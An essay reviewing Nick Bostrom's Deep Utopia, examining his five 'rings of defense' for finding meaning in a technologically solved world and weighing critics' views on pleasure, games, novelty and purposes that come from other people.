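# Nick Bostrom's five rings of defense: can life in a solved world keep its meaning?

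## Why a solved world threatens purpose

*Deep Utopia* (2024) is a book by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His earlier bestseller, *Superintelligence* (2014), was about how advanced AI could end in disaster. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes instead that people build machines that surpass them at nearly everything, keep those machines safe, govern them sensibly and enjoy the resulting wealth. He then asks what anyone would have left to live for.

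*Deep Utopia* covers a week of fictional lectures by an older version of Bostrom, with a chapter for each day from Monday to Saturday. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes students who interrupt, handouts, allegorical stories assigned as reading, and three friends who gatecrash the lectures and discuss them afterwards at the public baths. The lectures end without a summary. Ginevra Davis notes in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that a college dean cancels the last one before the speaker can reveal the meaning of life.

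### Five kinds of utopia

Bostrom's book considers life at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly every technology that is physically possible. He defines this state as control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". In a solved world, people have solved their practical problems as far as anyone can.

Even in a solved world, some wishes go unmet. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the podcaster Spencer Greenberg the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-meter yacht and the other builds a 210-meter one, the first has to add another 20 meters, and so on. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Goods that people value for having more or better than someone else are called positional goods, and status is the most familiar of them.

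Bostrom leads up to the solved world through milder utopias, in a sequence that Daniel Smith sets out in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. The first is a utopia of governance and culture, where people live under better laws and customs, whether feminist, Marxist or other. The second is a post-scarcity utopia, where resources are abundant but people still have to work to use them. In the third, a post-work utopia, nobody has to sell their labor, though some may keep working for status. The fourth is the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world he could skip both and have cleaner teeth and a fitter body than before. The fifth is a plastic world, a solved world in which people can also reshape their own bodies, minds and desires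 at will.

Endless food and rest look like paradise mainly to people who lack them. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, which had both, but Bostrom remarks to Greenberg that people with full refrigerators would hardly call that a utopia now. He also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that people as rich as we are would scarcely need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, we work perhaps 25 percent less, and we have used most of the gain to buy more things.

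Bostrom accepts that people want more money, but denies that this record shows they will always have a reason to work for it. Wanting more money gives a person a reason to work only if somebody will pay for the work, and with a few exceptions nobody will once a machine does it better and more cheaply.

### The purpose problem

The problem goes deeper when we apply this reasoning about jobs to everything else people do. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom describes purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards over time, using a range of abilities. On this description, the goal must be worth reaching, and reaching it must require the person's own effort.

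In a post-instrumental world the first condition still holds, because health, knowledge and a pleasant home are as valuable as ever. The second condition fails because people can achieve nearly every such goal by asking the AI. They can still do the work themselves, but the goal no longer gives them a reason to, since they could get the same result, or a better one, without effort.

Someone who runs to stay fit uses running as a means to a healthy body. Hammerton reports Bostrom's suggestion that nanobots, which are microscopic machines, could condition people's bodies while they slept. Being healthy would be as valuable as before, but running would no longer contribute to it. Studying would also become unnecessary if an AI could edit new information and skills directly into a brain. A person who wanted to read Greek could wake up able to read it. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously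 and devotes a five-page handout with footnotes to it.

*AI and the meaning of life*, Anthony Cuthbertson's interview and report for *The Independent*, quotes Bostrom's speculation that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent. Exercise would then be merely unnecessary, but a mother or father who insisted on raising their child themselves would be doing the child a slight harm.

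The nanobots give someone who runs for pleasure no reason to stop, because the argument applies only to effort people make for the sake of a result. But Davis reads Bostrom as finding that many activities people consider valuable in themselves have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it. This seems plausible for shopping and less so for conversation. It is also hard to check by introspection, because nobody has yet lived in a world where activities such as gardening serve no practical purpose.

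Bostrom distinguishes between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work, but people still have other reasons for effort. His answer, which Hammerton finds persuasive, is a leisure culture that would educate people for hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and good conversation instead of employment. In deep redundancy, people lose the practical reasons for almost any effort, including exercise, study and hobbies, which is a problem for the leisure culture too. An accountant replaced by software can take up gardening or collecting antiques, but Calum Chace, in his account of the book, lists both among the pastimes that would feel pointless under deep redundancy.

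In a plastic world, where people can edit their own minds, boredom and low spirits wouldn't last long. People could remove the despair of feeling useless and even give themselves a powerful sense of purpose. The remaining worry is that this sense of purpose would be false, because they would feel needed when they weren't.

Bostrom's best-known image for the problem is the exoskeleton, the hard outer casing that holds an insect's soft parts together and gives them a shape. He suggests that the many necessities of life, such as paying the rent and looking after one's teeth, do the same for the human soul. Without them, people might turn into contented "pleasure blobs", or something else might have to hold them in shape. Unlike the argument about shortcuts, the image accounts for how necessities shape a life even when people don't see them as sources of meaning. The need to pay rent, for example,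 settles when a person gets up, whom they meet and which skills they acquire. Every human being so far has lived under necessities of some kind, so no one can say from experience how a person would fare without them.

### Five rings, read two ways

Against this threat Bostrom sets five kinds of value that could survive in a solved world. In the phrase that Cuthbertson reports, they are "five rings of defence":

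1. Hedonic valence: how good or bad an experience feels.
2. Experience texture: what an experience contains besides pleasure, such as beauty or understanding.
3. Autotelic activity: activity worth doing for its own sake.
4. Artificial purpose: a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to strive for, as in a game.
5. Sociocultural entanglement: ties to people, communities and traditions that call for a person's own effort.

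Bostrom hopes to find natural purposes mostly in the fifth ring. These are reasons for effort that a person did not invent just to have a purpose.

How the rings relate to one another is less clear than it looks from the list. When Bostrom explains them aloud to Greenberg, he starts with an empty slate and adds values one at a time. Pleasure goes on first, then the contemplation of beauty and truth. He says they can put those two "in the bank" and look for more, and he adds games, then ties to other people. On this additive reading, each ring contributes its own value, and a life in utopia is as good as all these values combined.

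Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads the book as a series of solutions, each for people with a stricter standard of what counts as cheating than the last. He begins with wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain, which guarantees everyone at least a life of bliss. People who consider that cheating can appreciate great art, and those who find art too passive can play sports and games with a real chance of failure. Others want to make a difference to somebody, and the series continues from there.

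The two readings give different results when a ring is weak. Suppose artificial purposes turn out to be worth very little, so that having a made-up goal is no better than having none. On the additive reading, utopia loses one source of value. Its pleasure is as intense as before and its beauty as great, and the total value may still be far greater than that of any present-day life.

On Alexander's reading, the same failure is more serious, because a person who was relying on the fourth ring had already rejected the first three as cheating. More pleasure wouldn't help that person, who can only move outward and hope that the fifth ring holds. For people with the strictest standards, who can accept only the fifth ring, the entire defense depends on it. Alexander starts to find the solutions "a little gimmicky" around that point, where people arrange to need things from one another. Alexander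 softens the conclusion by adding that people with these standards would still have their bliss, and that most people alive today don't make a unique contribution to the world either.

Bostrom's wording mostly fits the additive reading, but he introduces the last ring by imagining someone who complains that the goals in games are fake, which is the pattern Alexander describes. Perhaps each reading is right about a different question. Adding up goods makes sense for judging how good a life in utopia would be overall. But the purpose problem is a complaint that one particular good is missing, and having many other goods doesn't restore it.

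### What Bostrom leaves out, and whether the question is worth asking

Bostrom wants the book to put readers in a state of mind to think about the matter for themselves. On Clearer Thinking he says that it "isn't trying to sell utopia" and that it isn't structured as a thesis followed by an argument. He also has in mind a future group, perhaps in an AI lab or a government, that has to decide what kind of future to aim for and could use something to read beforehand. Hammerton agrees that the book has no central thesis but is less happy about it, since Bostrom hedges on several of the main questions.

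Bostrom sets aside the alignment problem, the technical task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also leaves out governance, which includes stopping people from using obedient machines for war or oppression, and the question of how to treat digital minds that might matter morally. Smith objects to the omission of governance. He thinks Bostrom mostly neglects class, and he asks who the utopia is for when the owners of the machines no longer need anyone else's labor.

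The other large omission weakens Bostrom's case for a solved world. The rings don't count the removal of a vast amount of human and animal suffering, which Bostrom tells Greenberg might alone be reason enough to want such a world. In the book, his lecturer says that reducing suffering should be a criterion of "the greatest, and possibly paramount, importance" in real decisions about the future. The rings cover only the good things that life in a solved world could contain, so if all five failed, it would not follow that people should prefer the world they have.

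The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the question deserves so much attention. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he calls it quite unlikely that creatures like us will long remain rich, at peace and in full control of a world full of vastly more capable beings. He would rather know what those beings will do. Even if people of our level of ability lived in such a world, he says, their values would not be much like Bostrom's, which he takes to be those of left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom says little about honor, the joys of conquest or having vast numbers of descendants, which have mattered enormously to other societies. Peter McCluskey makes a similar point in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024). He expects that his own feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal over a life of millions of years.

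The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a mechanism for the first half of Hanson's doubt in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). Evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast their bearers reproduce. Once a single AI system can copy itself and pass on a stable design, its lineage may grow exponentially, and even a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light has finite resources. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete for it with ten thousand superintelligences. In that world there would be plenty to strive for, so the purpose problem would not arise. According to Smith, Bostrom argues that population would need to be controlled across national borders, because growth would otherwise use up the abundance. Schwitzgebel and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whether such control could last, which is part of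 the governance problem that Bostrom assumes is solved.

Bostrom has a reply that doesn't depend on the forecast. In the opening lecture, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, he compares deep utopia to a "philosophical particle accelerator" because it creates extreme conditions in which people can study the basic constituents of their values. In ordinary life a parent's effort is useful, loving and enjoyable, and it is hard to tell which of these the parent values. Imagining the usefulness gone lets us consider the love and the enjoyment separately. David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, likewise holds that picturing a good AI future helps us understand meaning in the present. Unlike Hanson, he thinks that if we survive and remain human, we won't be all that different.

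This is a good answer to the charge that the scenario is improbable. It is a weaker answer to Hanson's point about values, because people can only use the exercise to examine the values they bring to it, and Bostrom brought those of people much like himself. A reader who cares most about honor or a long line of descendants would have to repeat the exercise and might get different results. Hammerton thinks the comparison is excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to it after the opening pages to say what he found.

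## Pleasure, rich experience and activity for its own sake

### Lasting pleasure and its critics

The first ring, hedonic valence (how good or bad an experience feels), covers more than bodily sensation. A man numbed from head to foot by an anesthetic can still feel glad that he survived an accident.

Drugs can already raise hedonic valence, but the effect wears off within hours and regular users often damage their health. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a letter to the reader from a possible future self, Bostrom attributes the difficulty to the brain, saying we are "not built for lasting bliss". In a plastic world, people could rebuild their brains.

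The rebuilding would have to be careful because bad feelings are useful. People born unable to feel pain often have health problems. McCluskey quotes Bostrom's proposed substitute, an "exoskin" of sensors too thin to see or feel. If someone put a hand on a hot plate, the exoskin would contract the muscles to pull the hand away without causing pain. Anxiety and grief would need substitutes too, and those are harder to design because it is less clear what grief is for. The letter's narrator advises readers to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right.

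The philosopher David Pearce favors raising people's hedonic set-point, the mood they tend to return to. Their days would then range from good to superb, and the differences could still guide their choices. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, contrasts this with utilitronium, matter rearranged to produce nothing but intense, uniform pleasure. He thinks that prospect appeals to almost no one, partly because the bliss wouldn't seem to be *theirs*. A person with a higher set-point would keep most of their values, memories and preferences. There is a little evidence that great happiness needn't be harmful, though it doesn't show whether anyone could sustain it for centuries. The blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), summarizing Bostrom's views on emotion, notes that excessive joy can become mania but that people can also experience extreme bliss without ill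 effects.

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom calls raw pleasure "intellectually uninteresting and trite" but thinks it might be the most important single thing in utopia. He doesn't argue for this at length there. The letter comes closer to giving a reason, as its narrator says pleasure is what separates despair from delight and aching boredom from a thrill. Pleasure can improve anything else a person does, even drinking tea. Pearce goes further on his website, HedWeb, claiming that all meaning derives from hedonic tone, which Bostrom doesn't need to accept in order to rank pleasure first.

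Bostrom suspects that people who sneer at the first ring are picturing drug addicts, and that they might easily change their minds if they could sample what would be on offer. The letter's narrator promises that a one-day visit would be enough. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom's essay in defense of radical enhancement, opens with a similar thought from the philosopher George Berkeley, who wrote that if we knew what it was to be an angel for one hour, we would return to this world with more loathing than we would now feel on entering a dungeon.

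Bostrom has a point that critics are poor judges of how something feels if they have never felt it. A passage of *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, makes a related point about digital copies of human minds. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but we can't infer from that whether a very different mind would suffer.

The favorable verdict that he expects after the sample may not show that the life is good. Suppose a clinic edits its patients' brains so that they approve of whatever happens to them there, whether it is bliss or counting the tufts in a carpet. They would all recommend the clinic, but their recommendations would be no evidence that it was good. Approval is evidence that a life is good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. If 95 percent of visitors would praise a good life and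 95 percent would also praise a bad one, we learn nothing from their praise, but we would learn a great deal if only 10 percent would praise the bad one.

In a plastic world, the technology that produces the pleasure could also change visitors' judgment of it. A fair trial would therefore raise their mood without altering their values or critical abilities. They would then return to normal and give their opinion a month later. Even then, some might only be craving another dose, as former smokers crave cigarettes without thinking that smoking is good for them. The critics' verdict before the trial isn't neutral either, since their distaste comes partly from their upbringing and a lifetime of seeing what drugs do. A careful trial could establish how good the pleasure feels, which is what the first ring is about, but not that a life full of it lacks nothing else, because some of what matters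 in a life may not affect how it feels.

### The experience machine and wireheading

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that some things matter in this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to give people any experiences they want, which they can't tell from real ones. If pleasure were all that mattered to us, and the machine provided more of it than ordinary life, we would have no reason to stay out. Nozick thinks we have several. First, we want to actually do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a reality that people have made and cuts us off from anything deeper.

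Nozick never tested whether people share his reluctance. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the reverse choice, asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to disconnect. Among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did, and among those told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did.

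De Brigard concluded that much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is a preference for the life one already has. That seems right, but it doesn't support the view that only pleasure matters. If the students had cared only about pleasure, they should have been keener on Monaco than on an unknown life, and if they had cared only about reality, they should have been willing to go to prison. They seem to have cared about comfort, familiarity and reality, though 72 people divided among three stories is a small sample.

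Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people about a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, which is closer to the first ring on its own. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future. Bostrom could reply that none of them had felt such pleasure.

The thought experiment counts against hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it, but it doesn't establish which other theory is right. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a version in which the only drawback is that people can no longer satisfy their desires in the real world, and uses it to support the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The result fits equally well with an objective list theory, on which several different things, which can include pleasure, are good for a person. The thought experiment also doesn't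 show how much pleasure is worth relative to other goods. Bostrom can therefore agree with Nozick and keep his first ring, as long as he doesn't claim that it is enough.

People who enter Nozick's experience machine also have to leave the real world to get their pleasure, but people in a plastic world would not. Wireheading produces pleasure directly in the brain, without a simulation. Alexander imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy they felt at the birth of their first child, mixed with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. The woods and the walk are real, but the joy still seems wrong because it doesn't fit its surroundings, since no child has just been born and the walker has discovered nothing. Alexander says the worry is that such feelings would be "objectively wrong and contemptible". On the additive reading of the rings, the walker's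 pleasure still counts, but a person who regards it as cheating will want the feeling to be about something.

### Pleasure with something in it

The second ring, experience texture, adds an object for pleasure. Bostrom's examples on Clearer Thinking are contemplating beauty, understanding truths and admiring goodness. He compares them to a traditional idea of heaven, in which people contemplate perfect goodness in the form of God and feel love and happiness as a result.

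Suppose one woman feels wonderful because a device is stimulating her brain, and another feels exactly as good because she has just understood why there are infinitely many prime numbers. Is the second experience better? The philosopher Joshua Shepherd thinks the complex overall shape of an experience affects its value, as does its valence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats the role of complexity and richness as an open question. If Pearce is right that everything derives from hedonic tone, the two experiences are equally valuable and the second ring adds nothing of its own. Most people would probably choose the second experience, but perhaps only because they associate brain stimulation with addiction.

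Truth also connects the second ring to the world outside a person's head. People can have a powerful feeling of insight without having understood anything. As Alexander points out, they often describe an MDMA trip as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and utopian engineers could easily produce the same feeling. But a person can *understand* that there are infinitely many primes only if there are. This answers part of Nozick's complaint about losing touch with reality, though it works better for some objects than for others. Someone inside the experience machine can still follow a real proof or hear a real fugue, but a friend whose kindness they admire there may not exist.

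Better minds could find more to appreciate. In the posthuman essay, Bostrom describes a person who gradually begins to notice layers of structure in familiar music that had escaped them. By their 170th birthday, they are listening to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. In the letter, he asks what harmonies might already be around us that we cannot hear. Cuthbertson, in The Independent, mentions quantum physics and natural beauty as subjects that cognitive enhancement could open up, and Hammerton sees the "heartrending beauty" of such experiences as a large part of Bostrom's optimism.

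Bostrom concedes that we can imagine only the early stages. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes the blog Hands and Cities, warns that people who picture utopia as a cleaned-up version of the present may drastically underestimate how good it could be. His warning is reasonable, but it gives us no way to estimate the value of experiences nobody has had. The comparison with music is more useful. A deaf person can have good evidence that hearing people get something valuable from a concert, and we may be in a similar position with senses that no human has yet.

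### Can interesting things run out?

People in a plastic world could edit out the feeling of boredom, but that wouldn't make their lives interesting. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs, and he still exults after hundreds of thousands of them, even though his life is extremely boring.

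Bostrom thinks that a person and a whole civilization could both run out of interesting things. For a person, the decline starts early. He tells his students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. In a passage that the investor Steve Jurvetson quotes on steve.blog (2024), Bostrom expects diminishing returns "quite quickly", after which each further year of life brings less that is new. For civilization, he predicts that interestingness will peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, perhaps for a decade. It would then fall far below its level in even the relatively stagnant periods of human history, because people or machines might already have made the most important discoveries.

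Jurvetson calls this forecast "patently false". He argues that each idea recombines earlier ones, so every new idea increases the number of possible combinations and we will never get through them all. With ten ideas there are 1,023 ways to pick one or more of them, and with twenty there are more than a million. He adds that the only way to learn how some processes turn out is to run them. But novelty alone doesn't keep people interested. A computer could print new strings of random letters forever, and few people would keep reading. Bostrom's claim is about *important* discoveries, so Jurvetson would have to show that these never run out either.

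A person's supply of rich experience also depends on how their mind develops. In an earlier essay, Bostrom wonders whether Beethoven and Goethe, if they were still alive, would have become rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth, or would have kept growing as artists. If their minds had kept growing, they might have found more at three hundred in works they had exhausted at sixty.

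According to Alexander, Bostrom also suggests that people who run out of art could alter their standards of interest a little and learn to notice finer distinctions. This seems close to Peer's solution, since people who can edit what interests them can find anything interesting. The difference may be whether the new standard helps them notice something that is really there. A trained wine taster detects real differences in the wine, while Peer sees nothing new in the next chair leg and has only made himself enjoy it more. Bostrom writes that someone with enough aesthetic sensitivity could be fascinated by a duck's beak for weeks. This is more convincing if the beak has enough detail for them to keep noticing new things for that long.

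Life in a civilization that had stopped developing might not be monotonous. Bostrom compares it to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules within fixed limits but produces an inexhaustible variety of patterns. This would satisfy someone who wants each day to differ from the last, but not someone who wants to discover new rules.

Bostrom uses a cup of tea to argue that we may not need so much novelty. A few decades of study might permanently use up what a person finds interesting in Shakespeare, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. The example shows that a life can contain goods that don't depend on novelty, which makes the loss of novelty easier to bear, though it doesn't show that interesting things last forever. Bostrom also observes that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people living through them.

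People could also make the supply last longer. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that someone with an extremely long life might not want to learn the answers to all the great mysteries at once. Ignorance might become scarce, and people might save some of it, like a bottle of vintage champagne, for a special occasion. After many pages on the subject, McCluskey realized he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued. This is understandable, because tea offers enjoyment and the kaleidoscope offers variety, but neither offers much to someone who wants to discover something important that nobody knows.

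### Acting when pleasure is on tap

The first two rings, pleasure and rich experience, don't require a person to do anything. Bostrom says on Clearer Thinking that utopia so far contains no activity or pursuit, and asks why people couldn't also do things that are valuable in themselves. Such activities are called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Dancing, singing in the kitchen and talking with a friend can all be autotelic. Bostrom moves straight on to games in the interview, but none of these activities needs a score or a finish line.

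Unlimited pleasure lying down would remove the reason to dance only if dancing were just a way to get pleasure. Nozick's first reason for staying out of the experience machine was that we want to do things as well as experience them. If he is right, pleasure from another source doesn't replace dancing. Call the greatest pleasure that technology can provide *p*. A person lying down gets *p*, and so does a dancer with the same technology. If dancing also has some value of its own, *a*, the dancer gets *p* + *a*, which is better however small *a* is. A strict hedonist will say that *a* is zero, in which case there is no reason to prefer either dancing or lying down.

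This assumes that people can move about and concentrate while feeling as good as possible. If the most intense bliss left them helpless, they would have to give up some of it to dance, and the size of *a* would matter. A blissful person also needs some motive to get up. Pearce's higher set-point would help with both problems, since people whose moods still varied could feel a little better dancing than lying down.

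Activity is also a reply to Nozick's remark about the blob, because someone who tells jokes, comforts a friend or improvises on a saxophone is witty, kind or musical in a way that a body in a tank is not. The saxophone example comes from Bostrom's posthuman essay, in which a person in the first stages of enhancement gives up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band. Alexander has a less energetic example, a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and spends the evening with a Jane Austen novel. Alexander says that this isn't the most fascinating life, but that nobody accuses the aristocrat of wireheading.

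The aristocrat's walk doesn't take much effort, though. If he turns back halfway, he misses some fresh air but leaves nothing undone. More demanding activities have a different problem, because technology could make the effort unnecessary. A pianist who loves playing may want to play a difficult sonata well, which today would take years of practice. In a plastic world she could have the skill put into her brain overnight and play just as beautifully in the morning. Playing would still be worth doing for its own sake, and she might enjoy practicing too, but nothing she wanted would depend on practice.

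## Goals people invent and goals that come from others

### Building the rules into the goal

The pianist could make practice necessary again by changing what she wants. If her goal is to *learn the sonata by practicing*, the overnight brain edit is no help, because accepting it would mean giving up that goal. In artificial purpose, the fourth ring, people likewise adopt goals that rule out the shortcuts.

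Bostrom's example on Clearer Thinking is golf. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, but a golfer wants to put it there herself, using only a club. A robot could drop the ball in for her, but even a better robot couldn't achieve her goal, because the goal requires her to do it herself.

The philosopher Bernard Suits worked out this structure in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), half a century before *Deep Utopia*. Anyone can describe a ball being in a cup without mentioning golf, but to win at golf a player has to get it there by permitted means. Shooting a boxer would keep him down for a count of ten, but it wouldn't win the match. In a game, the rules forbid more efficient means, and the players accept the rules just because they make the game possible. Suits summarizes playing a game, both here and in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978), as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

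Suits illustrates the players' attitude with two travelers, Smith and Jones. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and he is annoyed to learn of a rule against taking the quickest route, through B. Jones supports the rule. He has no particular interest in being at C, but he wants to get there before Robinson does, without going through B. In a solved world a machine could take Smith to his concert, but Jones would still have to make an effort.

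In a plastic world, the golfer could have a perfect swing put into her brain overnight and then play strictly by the rules the next morning. If she wants her training to matter, her goal must also limit how she acquires her skill, much as anti-doping rules do now. People already make such distinctions easily. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that climbers could hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and everyone knows that this would be cheating.

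### Predictable sport and chess after Deep Blue

Alexander has other reasons to doubt that sport would stay interesting. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training, and he thinks it is exciting because we don't fully understand either. If a computer could calculate from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly how much they would be able to lift in two years, a few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most closely. One of them would lose the gold medal because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team sports would be harder to predict, but a computer might still give the Red Sox a 78.6 percent chance of winning, with only some gusts of wind left unpredictable.

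Even if the computer predicts that the lifter will lift 150 kilos after two years of training, she still has to train for two years. She loses the suspense, but whether she also loses the game depends on how a game is defined. Yorke (2019) notes in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* that the French sociologist Roger Caillois made an uncertain outcome part of his definition of play. Suits's definition doesn't mention uncertainty. Predictability seems to harm contests more than personal challenges. Most people who enter a big-city marathon are certain that they won't win, and they run anyway, but few people would care to play in a final if they already knew the score.

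Chess offers a partial test. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today a free program on a phone can beat any human player, yet millions of people still play. We should expect this if chess players want to win by their own thinking, and it is good evidence that people can keep playing a game after machines become better at it.

It doesn't answer Alexander, because a program that plays better than two people can't predict which of them will win. The nearest thing in chess to his computer is the Elo rating system. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than their opponent's, their expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. That gives 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 for a player with a 200-point advantage, and 0.99 for one with an 800-point advantage. Chess websites usually pair people with similar ratings,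 which suggests that players do care about not knowing who will win. If a computer could predict the winner of every game, even between equals, some players might give up, and we can't learn how many from the history of chess since 1997.

They could agree not to look at the prediction, just as people avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded. They could also play games that involve some luck. Suits thinks games of pure chance appeal to bored people by creating hope and fear, and a shuffled deck would do this in utopia too.

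Alexander also worries that if athletes have robot bodies, the richest one will buy the best body and win. A league could require everyone to use the same model, or it could use handicaps. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* lists Go and golf with handicaps among the friendly games that experts play with novices. Alexander expects that enforcing any such rule would take "some kind of Luddite surveillance state", and that most sporting talent would consist of arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage. Online chess already has a mild version of this problem, since sites have to catch players who secretly consult a program, but it hasn't ruined the game. Some contests would presumably survive even in a plastic world, because not everyone can come first.

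### Zones without rescue

Some people want to risk something worse than losing. Alexander reports that *Deep Utopia* mentions, almost in passing, zones without the usual technology. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die.

A rule like the golfer's can't replace such a zone. If climbers agree that anyone who calls for rescue hasn't climbed the mountain, a rescued climber can't claim the climb, but a climber in trouble can still give up and be safe at home a moment later. The danger is real only if somebody makes rescue unavailable.

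Alexander asks what should happen if a climber dying in the crevasse shouts that they regret their choice and want to live. Rescuing them would remove the danger for future climbers, who would know that help is available, but refusing would mean letting someone die who could be saved with almost no effort. He considers whether climbers could agree on a safe word beforehand, and whether the law should allow zones without one. But a safe word that works brings back the option of giving up, except for a climber too badly hurt to say it.

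The climber chose the risk calmly and knew they might later beg to be rescued, which is a reason to leave them there. But they may have had no idea what dying in the cold would be like, and they now stand to lose a life that could have lasted thousands of years. The case for rescue seems stronger. As a compromise, rescuers could take as long to arrive as a mountain rescue team does today, which would keep much of the danger climbers face today. They would still be choosing to wait, however, while today's teams come as fast as they can.

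People would have to argue about laws like these, so Alexander suggests that politics might be another source of purpose in utopia. One advantage over climbing is that people wouldn't have to invent the disagreement.

### A life of nothing but games

Today's chess players also have jobs and families, so we can't infer much about a life of only games from their enjoyment of chess. In a post-instrumental world, every obstacle is unnecessary. The philosopher John Danaher concludes on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that all activities in such a world would be games in Suits's sense, and that nothing of value would depend on winning them. He had argued in an earlier essay for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, that games might still be valuable without solving any problems.

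Suits gave his own utopia an uneasy ending, which Liam Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. The inhabitants have everything they need, so they make games of carpentry and science. But they come to think that if their lives are merely games, those lives are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, ban the computers, and eventually forget that carpentry was ever a game.

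Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes Deborah Vossen's view that the Utopians could avoid this by playing for the sake of "being-in-the-zone", a mindful state of contemplating goods such as truth, beauty and love. That would give their games a point, but the point would be a rich experience, which the second ring already covers and which a brain edit might produce without the game.

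Yorke objects that we have no rational basis for calling a life of games ideal, because we can't imagine a culture that has left practical needs behind. If he is right, we should be equally cautious about Suits's gloomy ending. Still, the Utopians' complaint is familiar, and Bostrom takes it seriously. He grants that the goals in golf and computer games are "fake purposes in some sense", and he looks for natural purposes as well.

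### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom finds most natural purposes in sociocultural entanglement, the fifth ring. In his simplest case, person A cares about person B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would do a certain thing personally. If A sends a machine to do it, B's wish isn't fulfilled, so A doesn't get what A wanted either. As in golf, the goal specifies who has to act, but here that requirement comes from someone else.

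Bostrom admits that this version is "a bit hokey" and says that subtler ones are common. Greenberg suggests a wedding speech as an example. An AI might write a better one than the bride's oldest friend, but the bride would be disappointed to learn that her friend had put no thought into it. According to The Independent, Bostrom also has in mind a handmade gift meant to express a particular feeling.

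Parenting is a harder case, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that Bostrom isn't sure it will remain a refuge for humans. The two-person case doesn't apply to a newborn, who has no wish about who changes the diapers. But in his interview with Bi, Bostrom gives parents another reason to stay involved, which is that continuing an existing relationship has value in itself. Replacing the parent with a robot would lose that value even if the robot looked identical and nobody ever noticed. Parents would have to weigh this against whatever the robot did better. They might let it watch for dangerous fevers and still read the bedtime story themselves.

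Traditions can also call for personal effort. Bostrom says some traditions would not count as continuing if people built robots to perform their rituals. Alexander adds that a robot can't fast for us on Yom Kippur, and he imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, a wish only they can grant.

Bostrom suspects that there are many more such reasons for acting, including honoring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He calls these subtler reasons quiet values, and he thinks pain, injustice and the need to earn a living now hide them, as the sun hides the stars by day. Without those urgent concerns, people might notice quiet values and rightly give them more weight. Many of these values would require a person's own effort, because the aesthetic significance of an act often depends on who did it, why and how.

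The image assumes that the stars are real. People who spend a long time in complete darkness sometimes see lights that don't exist, and people with nothing urgent to do might come to see importance where there isn't any, like Suits's Utopians with their carpentry. One test of a value is whether busy people also recognize it. Honoring the dead does well on this test, since families have gone to great trouble to bury their relatives properly even during wars. A value that nobody had felt until every other need was met would be more doubtful.

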